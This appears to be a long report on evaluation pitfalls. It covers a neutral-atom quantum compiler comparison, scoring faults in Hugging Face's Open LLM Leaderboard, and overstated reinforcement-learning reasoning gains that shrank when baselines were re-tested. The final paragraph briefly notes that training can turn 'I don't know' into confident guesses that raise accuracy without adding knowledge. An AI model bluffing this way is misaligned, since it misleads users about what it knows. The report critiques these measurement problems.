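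Khusainov and colleagues fixed bugs and aligned assumptions in the same study but did not measure the two effects separately. Doing so would have required starting from the original set-up and changing one thing at a time. Some of the effects can be estimated from the published numbers, and the estimates in this section are again this report's own calculations.

The most visible change, a higher CZ gate fidelity, does not affect this gap. Khusainov and colleagues describe their hardware values as close to DasAtom's, but they set CZ gate fidelity to 99.96%, while Huang and colleagues used 99.5%. The error per gate is 12.5 times smaller. Over 870 gates, this raises the CZ gate factor from 1.3% to 70.6%. However, neither DasAtom nor Enola adds CZ gates, so the factor is the same for both and cancels when one score is divided by the other. The change does help compilers that insert SWAP gates,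 because a SWAP now lowers the score by about 0.12% instead of 1.5%.

Transfer fidelity also changed, from 100% to 99.99%. This widens the gap by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 because Enola makes more transfers.

With equal gate counts and perfect transfers, the original 415.8 must come entirely from idle time. To produce that ratio, Enola's atoms must have waited about 9.05 seconds longer in total (1.5 s × ln 415.8), or 0.30 seconds per atom. In the new evaluation at 6 µm, the total difference is 2.56 seconds. Because idle time is in the exponent of the formula, cutting the difference to a little over a quarter lowers the ratio from 415.8 to 5.6. Enola's extra transfers then raise it to 8.1.

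The question is why Enola's idle time was so much longer in the original comparison. The counts by Gao and colleagues allow a rough answer. Their run of Enola made 3,478 transfers and moved atoms over 1,923 grid steps in total, while DasAtom made 460 transfers and covered 312 steps. Putting these counts into DasAtom's published formula gives:

| Enola's spacing | How long Enola's moves take | Estimated gap |
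|---|---|---|
| 15 µm | Enola's square-root rule | Up to about 200 |
| 15 µm | Distance ÷ speed | About 9 |
| 1 µm (and 1 µm for DasAtom) | Distance ÷ speed | About 3.5 |

The first row is an upper limit because its calculation uses one length for all large moves and another for all small ones. The square-root rule makes such a difference because Enola made 4,681 tiny adjustments, which take much longer under that rule than at constant speed.

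Huang and colleagues' paper gives movement time as distance divided by speed. With that rule, these counts produce a gap of about 9-fold, far short of 415.8. The original figure may therefore include movement times from Enola's own code, which contained the fixed values that Khusainov later found. This is only a guess, since the counts come from a later run. If it is right, most of the shrinkage comes from movement times, and it is hard to say how much of that is due to a bug and how much to a different assumption. The barrier bug probably had no effect on this circuit, because Gao and colleagues counted 870 CZ gates, exactly the number it needs.

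The spacing between atoms explains less, a factor of about 2.6 in this estimate. Huang and colleagues had argued that spacing was not the main reason for DasAtom's lead, because increasing it from 1 to 20 µm hardly lowered DasAtom's score. But DasAtom moves its atoms relatively little, and the same test showed a clear effect on Enola, whose spacing is in question.

Enola spaces its sites widely because its laser lights up all the atoms at once, and any two atoms within the interaction radius then perform a gate. To prevent unwanted gates, Tan and colleagues keep the sites 2.5 times the radius apart, or 15 µm for a radius of 6 µm. On a grid with 1 µm steps and a radius of 2 µm, neighbouring atoms would interact whenever the laser fired. The common evaluator therefore lets Enola move atoms over short distances that would not work on its intended machine.

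### The missing laser term

The common evaluator also leaves out Enola's term for laser error, which covers atoms that the laser excites without performing a gate on them. DasAtom's formula has no such term either, so the omission cannot explain why the gap shrank from 415.8-fold. But it affects whether the smaller gap fairly compares the two tools on the machines they were designed for.

The size of the missing term follows from the counts by Gao and colleagues. Enola runs the circuit in 114 laser pulses, each of which hits all 30 atoms, for a total of 3,420 exposures. Of these, 1,740 belong to the 870 gates. The other 1,680 each have a fidelity of 99.75%, and together they reduce Enola's score by a factor of about 67. That factor would raise the re-evaluated gap from 4.9 to more than 300.

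That combination would be unfair to Enola because it pairs an old laser error with much better gates. In Tan and colleagues' values, an exposed atom has half the error of a two-atom gate. If the same proportion held for gates with 99.96% fidelity, an exposed atom would have a fidelity of 99.98%, the missing term would be a factor of only 1.4, and the gap would be about 6.8. The omission could be minor or could hide most of the difference, depending on how good the hardware is.

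Gao and colleagues, three of whom also developed DasAtom, scored the compilers with Enola's formula and constants. They set the laser error to zero for DasAtom because it assumes lasers that target individual atoms. On the 30-qubit Fourier transform, DasAtom scored 0.0037 and Enola 0.000000012, making DasAtom's score about 310,000 times higher. Without the laser error for Enola, DasAtom's score was still about 4,700 times higher.

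Another constant partly explains why their result is so far from 4.9. They gave each transfer a fidelity of 99.9%, as Enola's developers had done, and Enola makes about 3,000 more transfers than DasAtom. Those extra transfers alone account for a factor of about 20, which would fall to 1.35 at the common evaluator's 99.99%. An evaluator that assumes nearly perfect hardware makes compilers look more alike, because each extra operation lowers the estimated fidelity so little.

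Gao and colleagues attribute DasAtom's lead to lasers that can target individual pairs of atoms and to long-range interactions, which let atoms several steps apart interact without moving. They also scored an ideal schedule for Enola's kind of machine, one with the fewest possible moves. DasAtom scored 64 times higher than this ideal, and nearly ten times higher when they ignored the laser error, so better routing alone could not let Enola catch up. The laser and long-range advantages are hard to separate, because atoms can be packed closely enough for long-range interactions only if the laser can target individual pairs.

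The hardware advantage also has a drawback that neither formula includes. Gao and colleagues, like Tan and colleagues before them, note that current machines with individually addressed lasers have less accurate two-qubit gates. On this circuit, a drop in CZ fidelity from 99.5% to 99.0% would cancel the whole factor of 67. All these comparisons give both kinds of machine the same gate fidelity, which favours DasAtom.

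### Can a neutral evaluator compare different machines?

Tan and colleagues had warned that Enola could not be directly compared with compilers that assume individually addressed lasers, including one by HybridMapper's developers that combines SWAPs and moves. They argued that a compiler for such lasers should minimize the number of gates. Enola instead minimizes the number of laser pulses, which the common evaluator hardly rewards.

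The main objection to a neutral evaluator is that it can remove differences in what the tools are for, as well as arbitrary differences in how developers calculate their scores. The evaluator's hardware file has entries for the grid, the operation times and the fidelities, but none for how the laser reaches the atoms. A reader of the scores would not see that the evaluator leaves out the global laser that Tan and colleagues designed Enola for.

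Khusainov and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept, do not claim that their method is definitive, and warn against reading too much into the remaining gap. They could not determine why Enola's translated output places atoms so far apart before they interact. They also expect rankings to vary between types of circuit, and say that the choice of fidelities is critical when comparing SWAPs with moves. Their evidence suggests that the factor of 415.8 does not hold under different assumptions and should not be quoted as a property of the compilers alone. It does not establish that DasAtom is only a few times better.

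Another way to handle the hardware problem is not to rank tools built for different machines. In *A Neutral-Atom Quantum Compiler with Application-Specific Layout and Hub-Assisted Shuttling*, Satoh and Yoshida (2026) compare their compiler's hardware assumptions with those of Q-Pilot, which uses a laser that covers a whole zone. They conclude that the two are complementary and not in direct competition. They measure their compiler against a baseline with the same atom placement and against reduced versions of itself. This avoids an unfair comparison but gives little help to a user choosing between machines.

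Another option is to compare each compiler together with its intended machine. In *BRIDGE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from DasAtom's, tested a design that connects distant atoms through chains of atoms of a second element. They ran Enola in its native configuration on the same 21 circuits. Their design's modelled fidelity was 38 times Enola's by geometric mean, but the median advantage was only 3.7 times. They state that this does not show their design is better on an equal hardware budget. They also compared routing methods on their own machine design, which helps separate the compiler's contribution from the hardware's.

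A common evaluator can also take the type of machine as an input. *Compilation Strategies for Neutral Atom Quantum Architectures* (Campana, 2026) describes a framework that does this for fixed arrays, arrays with movable atoms, and machines with separate storage and gate zones. The user still has to choose which machines to compare, but that choice is visible.

The simplest remedy is to publish the score under both assumptions, as Gao and colleagues did for the laser error. Their results include Atomique, a compiler that inserts SWAP gates and needs 466 laser pulses, compared with Enola's 114. On the 30-qubit circuit, Enola's score is more than 10¹⁶ times Atomique's when the laser error is included, but Atomique's is about 19 times Enola's when it is left out. An evaluator that omitted this term would therefore reverse the ranking, even though it treated both compilers the same way.

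## The Open LLM Leaderboard: a shared harness exposes differences and hides its own faults

In 2023, three years before the compiler study, Hugging Face tried a common evaluator on a much larger scale. The company, which hosts AI models online, opened the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. In *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, it explained that one of its teams had tried to compare published results and found it nearly impossible. Developers published scores without the code used to produce them, and most chose prompts and settings that gave their own model the best chance.

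The leaderboard tested every model with the same set-up, using the LM Evaluation Harness from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. It covered more than 7,500 models in its first year, so one mistake in the harness could distort thousands of scores.

### One question, three ways to choose an answer

In 2023 users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. The gap was on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Meta had adapted code from the Berkeley researchers who created the test, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness. HELM, a harness from Stanford, contained a third implementation of the test. Hugging Face ran all three on the same models for *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*

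One MMLU question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. The correct option, A, is that it damaged support for the American economic model. The original MMLU code, HELM and EleutherAI's harness built almost the same prompt from this question. All three put five solved examples before the question. The original code and HELM began the prompt with a line naming the subject, which the harness left out. HELM and the harness added "Question:" before the question, and the harness also added "Choices:" before the options.

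The three implementations differed more in what they counted as the model's choice. A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters and ignored all other tokens. HELM took the most probable token overall and gave credit only if it was the correct letter. EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each whole answer, including both the letter and the text after it.

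These rules can disagree, as in the following example with invented numbers. Suppose the model's most probable next token is "The", at 30%, and the letters have the probabilities below. For simplicity, each word of an option is one token with a probability of 70% given the words before it.

| Option | Words in the option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
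| A (correct) | 12 | 25% | 0.35% |
| B | 11 | 20% | 0.40% |
| C | 10 | 10% | 0.28% |
| D | 8 | 5% | 0.29% |

The original code picks A and gives the model a point, while HELM picks "The" and gives none. The harness picks B, because the extra word in answer A lowers its score by more than A's lead on the letter.

EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* acknowledges that this method favours short answers. Averaging the log-probability over the answer's tokens would restore A as the chosen answer in this example, but models split text into tokens differently, so their averages are not quite comparable. According to the settings in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, the leaderboard did not apply this correction to MMLU. Length probably matters less in practice than in the example, because the options are in the prompt and a capable model can copy them with high confidence.

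Hugging Face published these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

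Falcon-40B came third under the first two programs and first under the harness. Falcon-7B rose from last under the original code to fifth under the harness, ahead of LLaMA-7B. Someone who trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B and tested it with the harness would have concluded that the training had failed.

The original code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points, so choosing from four letters rather than every token made little difference for these models. Most of the gap must come from something specific to the harness. The harness's scores are also closer together, because the strongest models lose up to 15 points and the three weakest gain between 7 and 10. When they have to choose a letter, those three score close to the 25% expected from guessing. They may recognize some correct statements without being able to match them to letters. If so, scoring the whole answer measures knowledge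 that the other programs miss.

Hugging Face did not declare any of the three methods the best. The original code gave the highest average score, but it limits the model to four letters, which gives weak models a hint. Methods that compare probabilities don't work for many commercial models, because their developers don't always reveal the probabilities.

### A bug inside the disagreement

Part of the gap came from a bug in how the harness split text into tokens. In the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that the leaderboard was running an old version of the harness, which encoded the prompt and the answer in a way that put LLaMA models at a disadvantage. If a program splits text in a way the model rarely saw in training, the model can give a correct answer too low a probability. The user expected newer code to raise LLaMA models' scores by about five points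 on average and to bring LLaMA-65B to 63.7%, which agreed with Meta's paper.

An average gain of five points does not explain a gain of fifteen for the largest model. Volunteers had also rewritten the harness's MMLU test to work like the original code, and neither the users nor Hugging Face measured the effects of the two changes separately. It is unclear how much of the difference came from a bug and how much from a different convention, as with the 415.8-fold gap between compilers.

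Some users also relied on an unreliable comparison. They cited another researcher's program, which gave LLaMA-65B about 63% and Falcon-40B only 49%, as evidence that Falcon's lead was false. Hugging Face replied that this program had the models write out their answers, whereas the original code compared probabilities. The program was in effect a fourth version of the test, and it gave Falcon a much lower score than the other three versions did.

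After Hugging Face moved the leaderboard to the corrected harness, outsiders still could not always reproduce its numbers. *MMLU reproducibility issue* (ykoreeda, 2023) reported that averaging the subject scores gave a different result from the one in the leaderboard's files. Hugging Face explained that it processed the harness's output further with its own code. It also warned in its documentation that scores vary slightly with the number of questions a model processes at once.

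### DROP and the full stop

In autumn 2023 Hugging Face added three tests to the leaderboard and ran more than 2,000 models on them. One was DROP, which requires a model to read a passage, count, sort or calculate something from it, and write its own answer instead of choosing an option. In the announcement, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, clefourrier (2023) wrote that many models struggled with DROP. Low scores could therefore easily be attributed to the models' difficulty with the task.

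But the DROP scores were too low. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* reports that most models got less than 10 out of 100. The company expected models with higher averages on four older tests to do better on DROP as well, but when it plotted the two against each other, only a few did.

DROP's main metric, F1, measures the overlap between the words in the model's answer and those in the correct answer. It combines the share of the model's words that are correct with the share of the correct words that the model wrote. If the model writes a correct one-word answer followed by 19 unrelated words, these shares are 5% and 100%, and F1 is 2 × 0.05 × 1 ÷ 1.05, or 9.5%. A correct answer can therefore get a very low score if the model keeps writing after it.

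Hugging Face first found a fault in how the scorer standardized numbers. In its example, the correct answer was 10, and the model wrote "10", added two line breaks and then started a new passage with the word "Passage". The scorer split text at spaces but not at line breaks, so it treated "10" and "Passage" as one unit. It then converted every unit that was a number to a decimal, which changed the stored answer to "10.0" but left the model's "10" as it was because it was still attached to a word. A later step separated "10" from "Passage", but the scorer then compared "10" with "10.0" and found no match.

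Zeno, an outside team, then examined the results of five models in detail. It found that no model got any decimal answers right, and that strong models with long outputs scored worse than weaker ones. Both problems pointed to the harness's rule for ending an answer, which stopped each model at its first full stop. An answer of 12.25 was therefore cut to 12. When the answer contained no full stop, a model that followed the pattern of the solved examples would finish its answer and then generate the first sentence of a new passage before the harness stopped it. The extra words lowered its F1 score.

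A leaderboard user, binhtang, found the same stopping fault by reading an output from the model Mistral 7B. The output began with the correct answer, 10, and continued with an invented passage about a basketball team. clefourrier replied that Hugging Face had already spent weeks investigating DROP.

Hugging Face cut each stored output at its first line break and re-scored it. The new DROP scores matched the models' performance on other tests much better. But re-scoring could not restore digits missing from decimal answers, and Hugging Face estimated that fully correcting the scores would mean generating new answers to more than half of the questions. The whole update had already taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP.

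Hugging Face also learned from EleutherAI's developers that the harness followed the official DROP code very closely. Comparing the harness's scorer with the official one would not have revealed the fault, because both contained it. The company removed DROP from the leaderboard until someone wrote a better version.

The same update had added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which had a similar fault. The harness cut off each answer at the first colon, so a reply that opened with "Let's work through this step by step:" would end before the first calculation. Some models, mostly from 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K but later did reasonably well on a harder mathematics test. Hugging Face acknowledged that the rule had unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models. GSM8K stayed until the company replaced the leaderboard's first version in June 2024, about half a year after it removed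 DROP.

### Re-marking 3,751 models

For the leaderboard's second version, Hugging Face and EleutherAI spent a couple of weeks checking the code and the models' outputs by hand. They corrected inconsistent examples and stopping rules that were too strict. Hugging Face had kept the first version on one fixed release of the harness to keep all its scores comparable, but people using newer releases got different results. For the second version, Hugging Face planned automatic tests to keep scores stable as the harness changed.

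One of the new tests was MATH, from which Hugging Face used the 1,324 hardest problems. The manual check did not prevent a serious marking problem. In July 2024, the user invalid-access asked why Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, scored only 2.72 (*What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score on HF Open LLM*). Another user wondered whether the program had failed to read the answers. Hugging Face found the problem while looking into Qwen models, whose scores were unusually low compared with their developers' own figures. It published its corrections in February 2025 in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*.

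The old program looked for the answer in a set closing sentence, which the five solved examples in the prompt demonstrated. It then converted the answer into a mathematical expression and compared that with the correct one. Each step could fail:

| Step | Example | What the old program did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the answer | A reply with the answer 5 in a formatted box | Found no answer |
| Converting it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read it as 0 |
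| Converting it | 100% | Found no answer |
| Comparing it | k = 1, when the stored answer is 1 | Marked it wrong |
| Comparing it | 0.333333, when the stored answer is 1/3 | Marked it wrong |

Only some of these are clearly bugs, such as reading an equation as 0. Hugging Face had announced the rule requiring a certain closing sentence and applied it to every model, so it could count as a legitimate design choice. But readers took the score as a measure of mathematical ability, and the company agreed that the rule was unsuitable for that purpose. Whether 0.333333 should count as 1/3 depends on how exact answers are supposed to be.

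Hugging Face replaced the old program with Math-Verify, a more flexible one it had developed, by changing three lines of code. It then re-evaluated all 3,751 models that developers had submitted since June 2024. On average, a model solved 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points. The average gain was 8.27 points in algebra, where answers are often sets or matrices, and some models gained almost 90 points in algebra or prealgebra.

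The fault depended on how a model wrote its answers, so the gains were very uneven and changed the ranking. A uniform gain of 4.66 points would have left it the same. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled. DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a box, and their scores almost tripled as a result. The top 20 in mathematics changed completely, and Nvidia's AceMath models now lead it. In the overall ranking, the first four places stayed the same, but many other models rose 200 places or more.

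The fault may also have led to a wrong conclusion about training. When Hugging Face launched the second version, it noticed that chat models sometimes did considerably worse on MATH than their base models, and suggested that some kinds of chat training impair mathematical ability by making models too wordy. Some of those models may instead have solved the problem but phrased the last sentence in their own way.

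Math-Verify makes assumptions too. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a test on 200 MATH problems in which the correct answer to one was stored as 10. The model answered 10%, which Math-Verify read as 0.1 and marked wrong. This happened with all nine versions of the model, so it lowered every score but did not affect the differences between them. The grading method had a larger effect on the scores. On one set of answers, accuracy was 43.0% when the program compared text and 50.0% when it compared the mathematical meaning of boxed answers. Hugging Face's table of repaired cases says Math-Verify extracted 4 from a box containing 41, which is either a misprint or another error.

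Soon afterwards, in March 2025, burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard was "completed, retired", and argued that many community rankings would be more sustainable than one company evaluating every model. A user objected that independent developers had lost the place where they could compare their models with everyone else's. Hugging Face now lists the leaderboard as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

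### How common such faults are

The leaderboard's faults became public because many people used it and could read the stored outputs. In Zhao and colleagues' study of 57 harnesses, scoring errors caused only 8.3% of all reported problems. But they caused 25.9% of those in the assessment stage, where the harness scores answers and combines the scores, more than any other cause.

These figures measure how often users report a problem, not how much damage it does. The DROP fault affected more than 2,000 models but could appear in such a count as a single report. An AI model did most of the sorting, after Zhao and colleagues checked its labels against their own on a sample. Two of the researchers initially agreed on 78% of the reports they both labelled, so the causes are not always clear-cut.

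One of the errors was in EleutherAI's version of BBQ, a test of social bias. Many BBQ questions do not give enough information to answer them, so the correct choice is an option such as "unknown". The harness's code identified these options by fixed positions in a list. When someone ran it on a dataset that arranged the answers differently, it misclassified more than 8,000 of them without an error message.

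Two evaluations can use the same harness and still run different pipelines. Zhao and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B scored 61.5% on the quiz test TriviaQA through one of the harness's two programs for running models and 7.0% through the other. The programs differed in how they split text into tokens and generated answers. Readers of a paper that named only the harness and the test could not have known which score to expect.

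*Safety Under Scaffolding* describes two faults in code for testing scaffolds, the programs that turn models into agents. In one test with two options, A and B, a scoring program written late and under time pressure also accepted other letters. This caused errors of 32 to 41 percentage points and distorted the ranking of the scaffolds. The researchers' main program did not have this problem because it checked that each letter was a valid option. The other fault was that the BBQ prompts were missing answer options. Four models on three scaffolds never chose "unknown", which at first looked like a large increase in bias.

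In the harness that recorded every script failure as a success, one part of the program correctly detected each failure, but a default setting in another part overwrote the result. Gilda and Gilda explain in *Position* that their unit tests, their integration tests and a look at the output all missed the bug, and that they found it only by examining the database in detail.

### Which check would have caught which fault

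A second pipeline would have exposed some of these faults but not others:

| Fault | Would a second pipeline have shown it? | A direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization in MMLU | Yes, Meta's scores did | Compare probabilities with the original code's on a few questions |
| Numbers before line breaks in DROP | Not if it used the official scorer | Replace the space after a number with a line break and score again |
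| Full stop in DROP | Only if it ended answers differently | Apply the stopping rule to the stored correct answers |
| Answer format in MATH | Yes, developers' own scores did | Count the replies with no readable answer and read a sample |
| Fixed positions in BBQ | Only if it identified "unknown" differently | Check the chosen option against the dataset's text |
| Invalid letters in a two-option test | Yes, the researchers' main program handled them correctly | Reject any letter that is not an option |
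| Failures recorded as successes | Yes, if it stored verdicts separately | Run a script that is certain to fail and read the stored result |

Developers' separate pipelines had made fair comparison difficult, but they also provided a check on the leaderboard. Without Meta's and Qwen's own scores, users would have had less reason to doubt it. For DROP, the large number of models helped reveal the problem instead. A developer who had tested one model and got a score of 8 could have blamed the model, but Hugging Face could see that thousands of scores did not follow the usual pattern.

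Both signals work best for large errors. A fault that lowers some models by two points would hardly stand out in a plot of 2,000 models, and developers' published scores often differ from independent ones by that much for legitimate reasons.

Direct checks can find smaller errors, and many take little effort. For example, a benchmark's own correct solutions should score 100% when run through the scorer. But this check would have missed the line-break fault in DROP, because a bare "10" scores correctly.

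Zhao and colleagues recommend catching such faults with metamorphic testing, which means changing an input in a way that should have a known effect on the score. Swapping a space for a line break should have no effect, so a lower score reveals a fault even if nobody knows the right score. They also recommend comparing each new metric with an independent implementation before release.

Only 8.8% of the harnesses in their study can warn users when scores get worse from one run to the next. Such warnings would help when an update breaks something, but not with DROP or MATH, where the fault was present from the first run. The tests that Hugging Face planned for the leaderboard's second version had the same limit, because a test that requires scores to stay the same also preserves any mistake already in them.

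A strange score can come from the model rather than from a fault in the harness. In one of Gilda and Gilda's experiments, scores never rose above 90.5% of the best known result, and they suspected their own code. But the limit was real, because the AI model kept choosing the same component for its solution, and that component could do no better.

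## Reasoning gains that shrank when every model was tested the same way

Many researchers had reported that reinforcement learning made small language models far better at mathematics. In 2025 two groups re-examined these claims, and much of the improvement disappeared when they re-tested the models in one pipeline or more carefully measured the models' scores before training. The 415.8-fold gap between compilers had shrunk in a similar way.

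In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several replies to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes replies like the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers report the gain as the model's score after this training minus its score before, called the baseline. A baseline that is too low therefore inflates the gain as much as a final score that is too high.

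### One set-up for about 30 models

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) first listed how developers had tested their models. The developers used at least five different evaluation programs. Some capped replies at about 3,000 tokens and others at 32,768, and they averaged results over one to 64 runs.

To measure how much such choices matter, the group then took nine models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and changed one setting at a time. They tested the models on AIME 2024 (30 questions from an American school competition), AMC 2023 (40 questions) and MATH500 (500 problems from the MATH test).

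| What changed | Largest reported change in score |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 15 points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC 2023 |
| Temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens) | 15 points |
| Top-p (how many unlikely tokens it may pick) | 8 points |
| Computer cluster | 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation program | 4.5 points on AIME 2024 |

A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random choices, so a new seed gives a new set of replies from the same model. One AIME question is worth 3.3 points, so a swing of 15 points is four or five questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues give the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points, but they later report standard deviations below 9 on AIME 2024, so 15 is more likely the full range.

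The gap between evaluation programs may also be due to chance. Over three runs of 30 questions, one model scored 22.2% in one program (20 of 90 correct) and 17.7% in the other (16 of 90). The other model tested this way scored 26.6% in both.

Scores also fell when short token caps cut off long solutions, and when instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) ran without the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message.

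For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues tested about 30 models on six mathematics tests. They used the same evaluation program, answer extraction method and type of computer throughout, and ran each small test with ten seeds and each larger one with three. They tuned the temperature, top-p and template separately for each model, then kept those settings for all six tests.

### Which gains survived

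Several teams had started from the same model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. These are the re-tested scores, in per cent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 84.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
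| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME, AMC and another competition test. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement and judged that only DeepScaleR clearly beat the starting model across the tests.

Their standard deviations show how firm that verdict is. On AIME 2024 they are 6.6 points for DeepScaleR and 4.8 for the starting model, with ten runs each:

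```
DeepScaleR's gain         37.0 − 28.7             = 8.3
Standard error of gain    √((6.6² + 4.8²) / 10)   = 2.6
```

The gain is more than three standard errors, so lucky seeds are unlikely to explain it. Open-RS2 gained 2.6 points, which is less than the standard error of 2.9. The evidence for STILL-3 is more mixed than the verdict implies. Its gain of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 is 2.6 standard errors, but its gain on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance.

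Reinforcement learning raised scores more when it started from a model with less previous training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, scored 64.3% on MATH500, and three versions that other teams trained from it scored between 76.5% and 79.4%. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. The gains on the 2024 AIME questions did not carry over to the 2025 questions. One of the three versions, Oat-Zero, improved from 20.7% to 28.0% in 2024 but only from 8.7% to 8.8% in 2025.

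Gains from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions from a stronger one, held up better in the common pipeline. OpenThinker scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for its starting model.

### Baselines scored too low

In a 2025 analysis of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that most of the reported gains were unclear because the papers' scores for the models before that training were too low. They compared these baselines with Qwen's official figures and with those of Hochlehnert's group. Prabhu also worked on the Hochlehnert group's critique, so the two are not independent.

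One of the seven papers had attracted attention for a very strange result. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved greatly on MATH500 even when the training program handed out rewards at random. With the re-tested baseline, the calculation changes like this:

```
Reported baseline                     49.4
Reported gain, random rewards       + 21.4
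Score after training                  70.8
Baseline from the re-test           − 64.3
Remaining gain                         6.5
```

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, made another surprising claim. They trained models on a single problem and found that this could work as well as training on 1,209 problems. The same subtraction for both papers gives:

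| Training | Reported baseline | Re-tested baseline | Claimed gain | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rewarded, 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Random rewards, 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box rewarded, 7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 13.8 | −1.1 |
| One training problem, 7B | 51.0 | 64.3 | 28.2 | 14.9 |
| One training problem, 1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 37.6 | 21.9 |

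This subtraction uses a score after training from the original pipeline and a new baseline from a better one. If the better pipeline also raised the trained model's score, the true gain would be larger than the one in the table.

Two other results suggest that the table is roughly right. Shao and colleagues repeated their training with different prompts, and three of the prompts led to similar final scores, although the baselines ranged from 49.4% to 63.2%. A better prompt thus helped the untrained model much more than the trained one. When Hochlehnert's group ran both the baseline and the trained models themselves, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 12 to 15 points, close to the 14.2 in the table's first row.

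### Which baseline is the right one?

Most of the gap between 49.4% and 64.3% comes from the prompt. When Shao and colleagues used the prompt from *A Sober Look* in their own pipeline, the untrained model scored 61.6%, which closes 12.2 points of the 14.9-point gap. Their original prompt was Qwen's official default, which was a reasonable choice but worked poorly for the model.

They also put a paragraph of meaningless Latin filler in front of each question, and the score rose to 68.8%. Compared with that score, random rewards would have added only 2 points. Other random texts did not always help, so the choice of this prompt was partly luck. But the result shows that the model has no single "correct" baseline.

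The one-example study contains an even stronger baseline. Wang and colleagues put their training problem, with a solution written by the model itself, into the prompt of the untrained 7B model. It scored 75.4% on MATH500, compared with 79.2% after training. Across six tests, the untrained model averaged 37.4% with this prompt and the trained model averaged 40.2%. The trained model was well ahead on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, but slightly behind on three others.

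Chandak and colleagues argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat what a user can get just by changing the prompt. That is a fair standard for the claim that training teaches new abilities. It matters less to someone who only wants a model that works with an ordinary prompt, since the whole gain is useful to them.

### What the criticized researchers answered

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's follow-up post to their random-reward result, agrees that different prompts lead to different baselines, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. It also reports that the team's results hold across several prompts. The direction of the effect may hold, but its size changes with the baseline. If training ends at about the same score whichever prompt is used, starting from 63.2% instead of 49.4% roughly halves the gain from correct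 rewards.

*Spurious Rewards* also offers an explanation for the gains that does not depend on the baseline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes its solutions as Python code, although it cannot run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers written this way from 65% to over 90%. The paper's 2026 conference version attributes this increase to a rule in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update, which can strengthen tendencies the model already has. Llama and OLMo models, which lack this tendency, often gained nothing. A prompt asking for Python raised the Qwen model's score by 15.0 points without this training, so the training is not needed to bring out the tendency.

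Wang and colleagues tested the objection on their own model. Rewarding any answer in the requested format, right or wrong, raised the 1.5B model's score from 36.0% to about 65%. When they instead rewarded correct answers to their one training problem, the score rose to 72.8%. They concluded that much of the gain, but not all, came from fixing the format.

### Has the problem gone away?

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* still gives the original gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points, but it recommends that researchers test several families of models and include random rewards as a control. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as unclear when such surprising results hold.

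Other critics have found problems that better baselines would not solve. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) points out that trained models sometimes get more compute in tests than their baselines. Training can also turn "I don't know" into a confident guess, which raises accuracy without adding knowledge.

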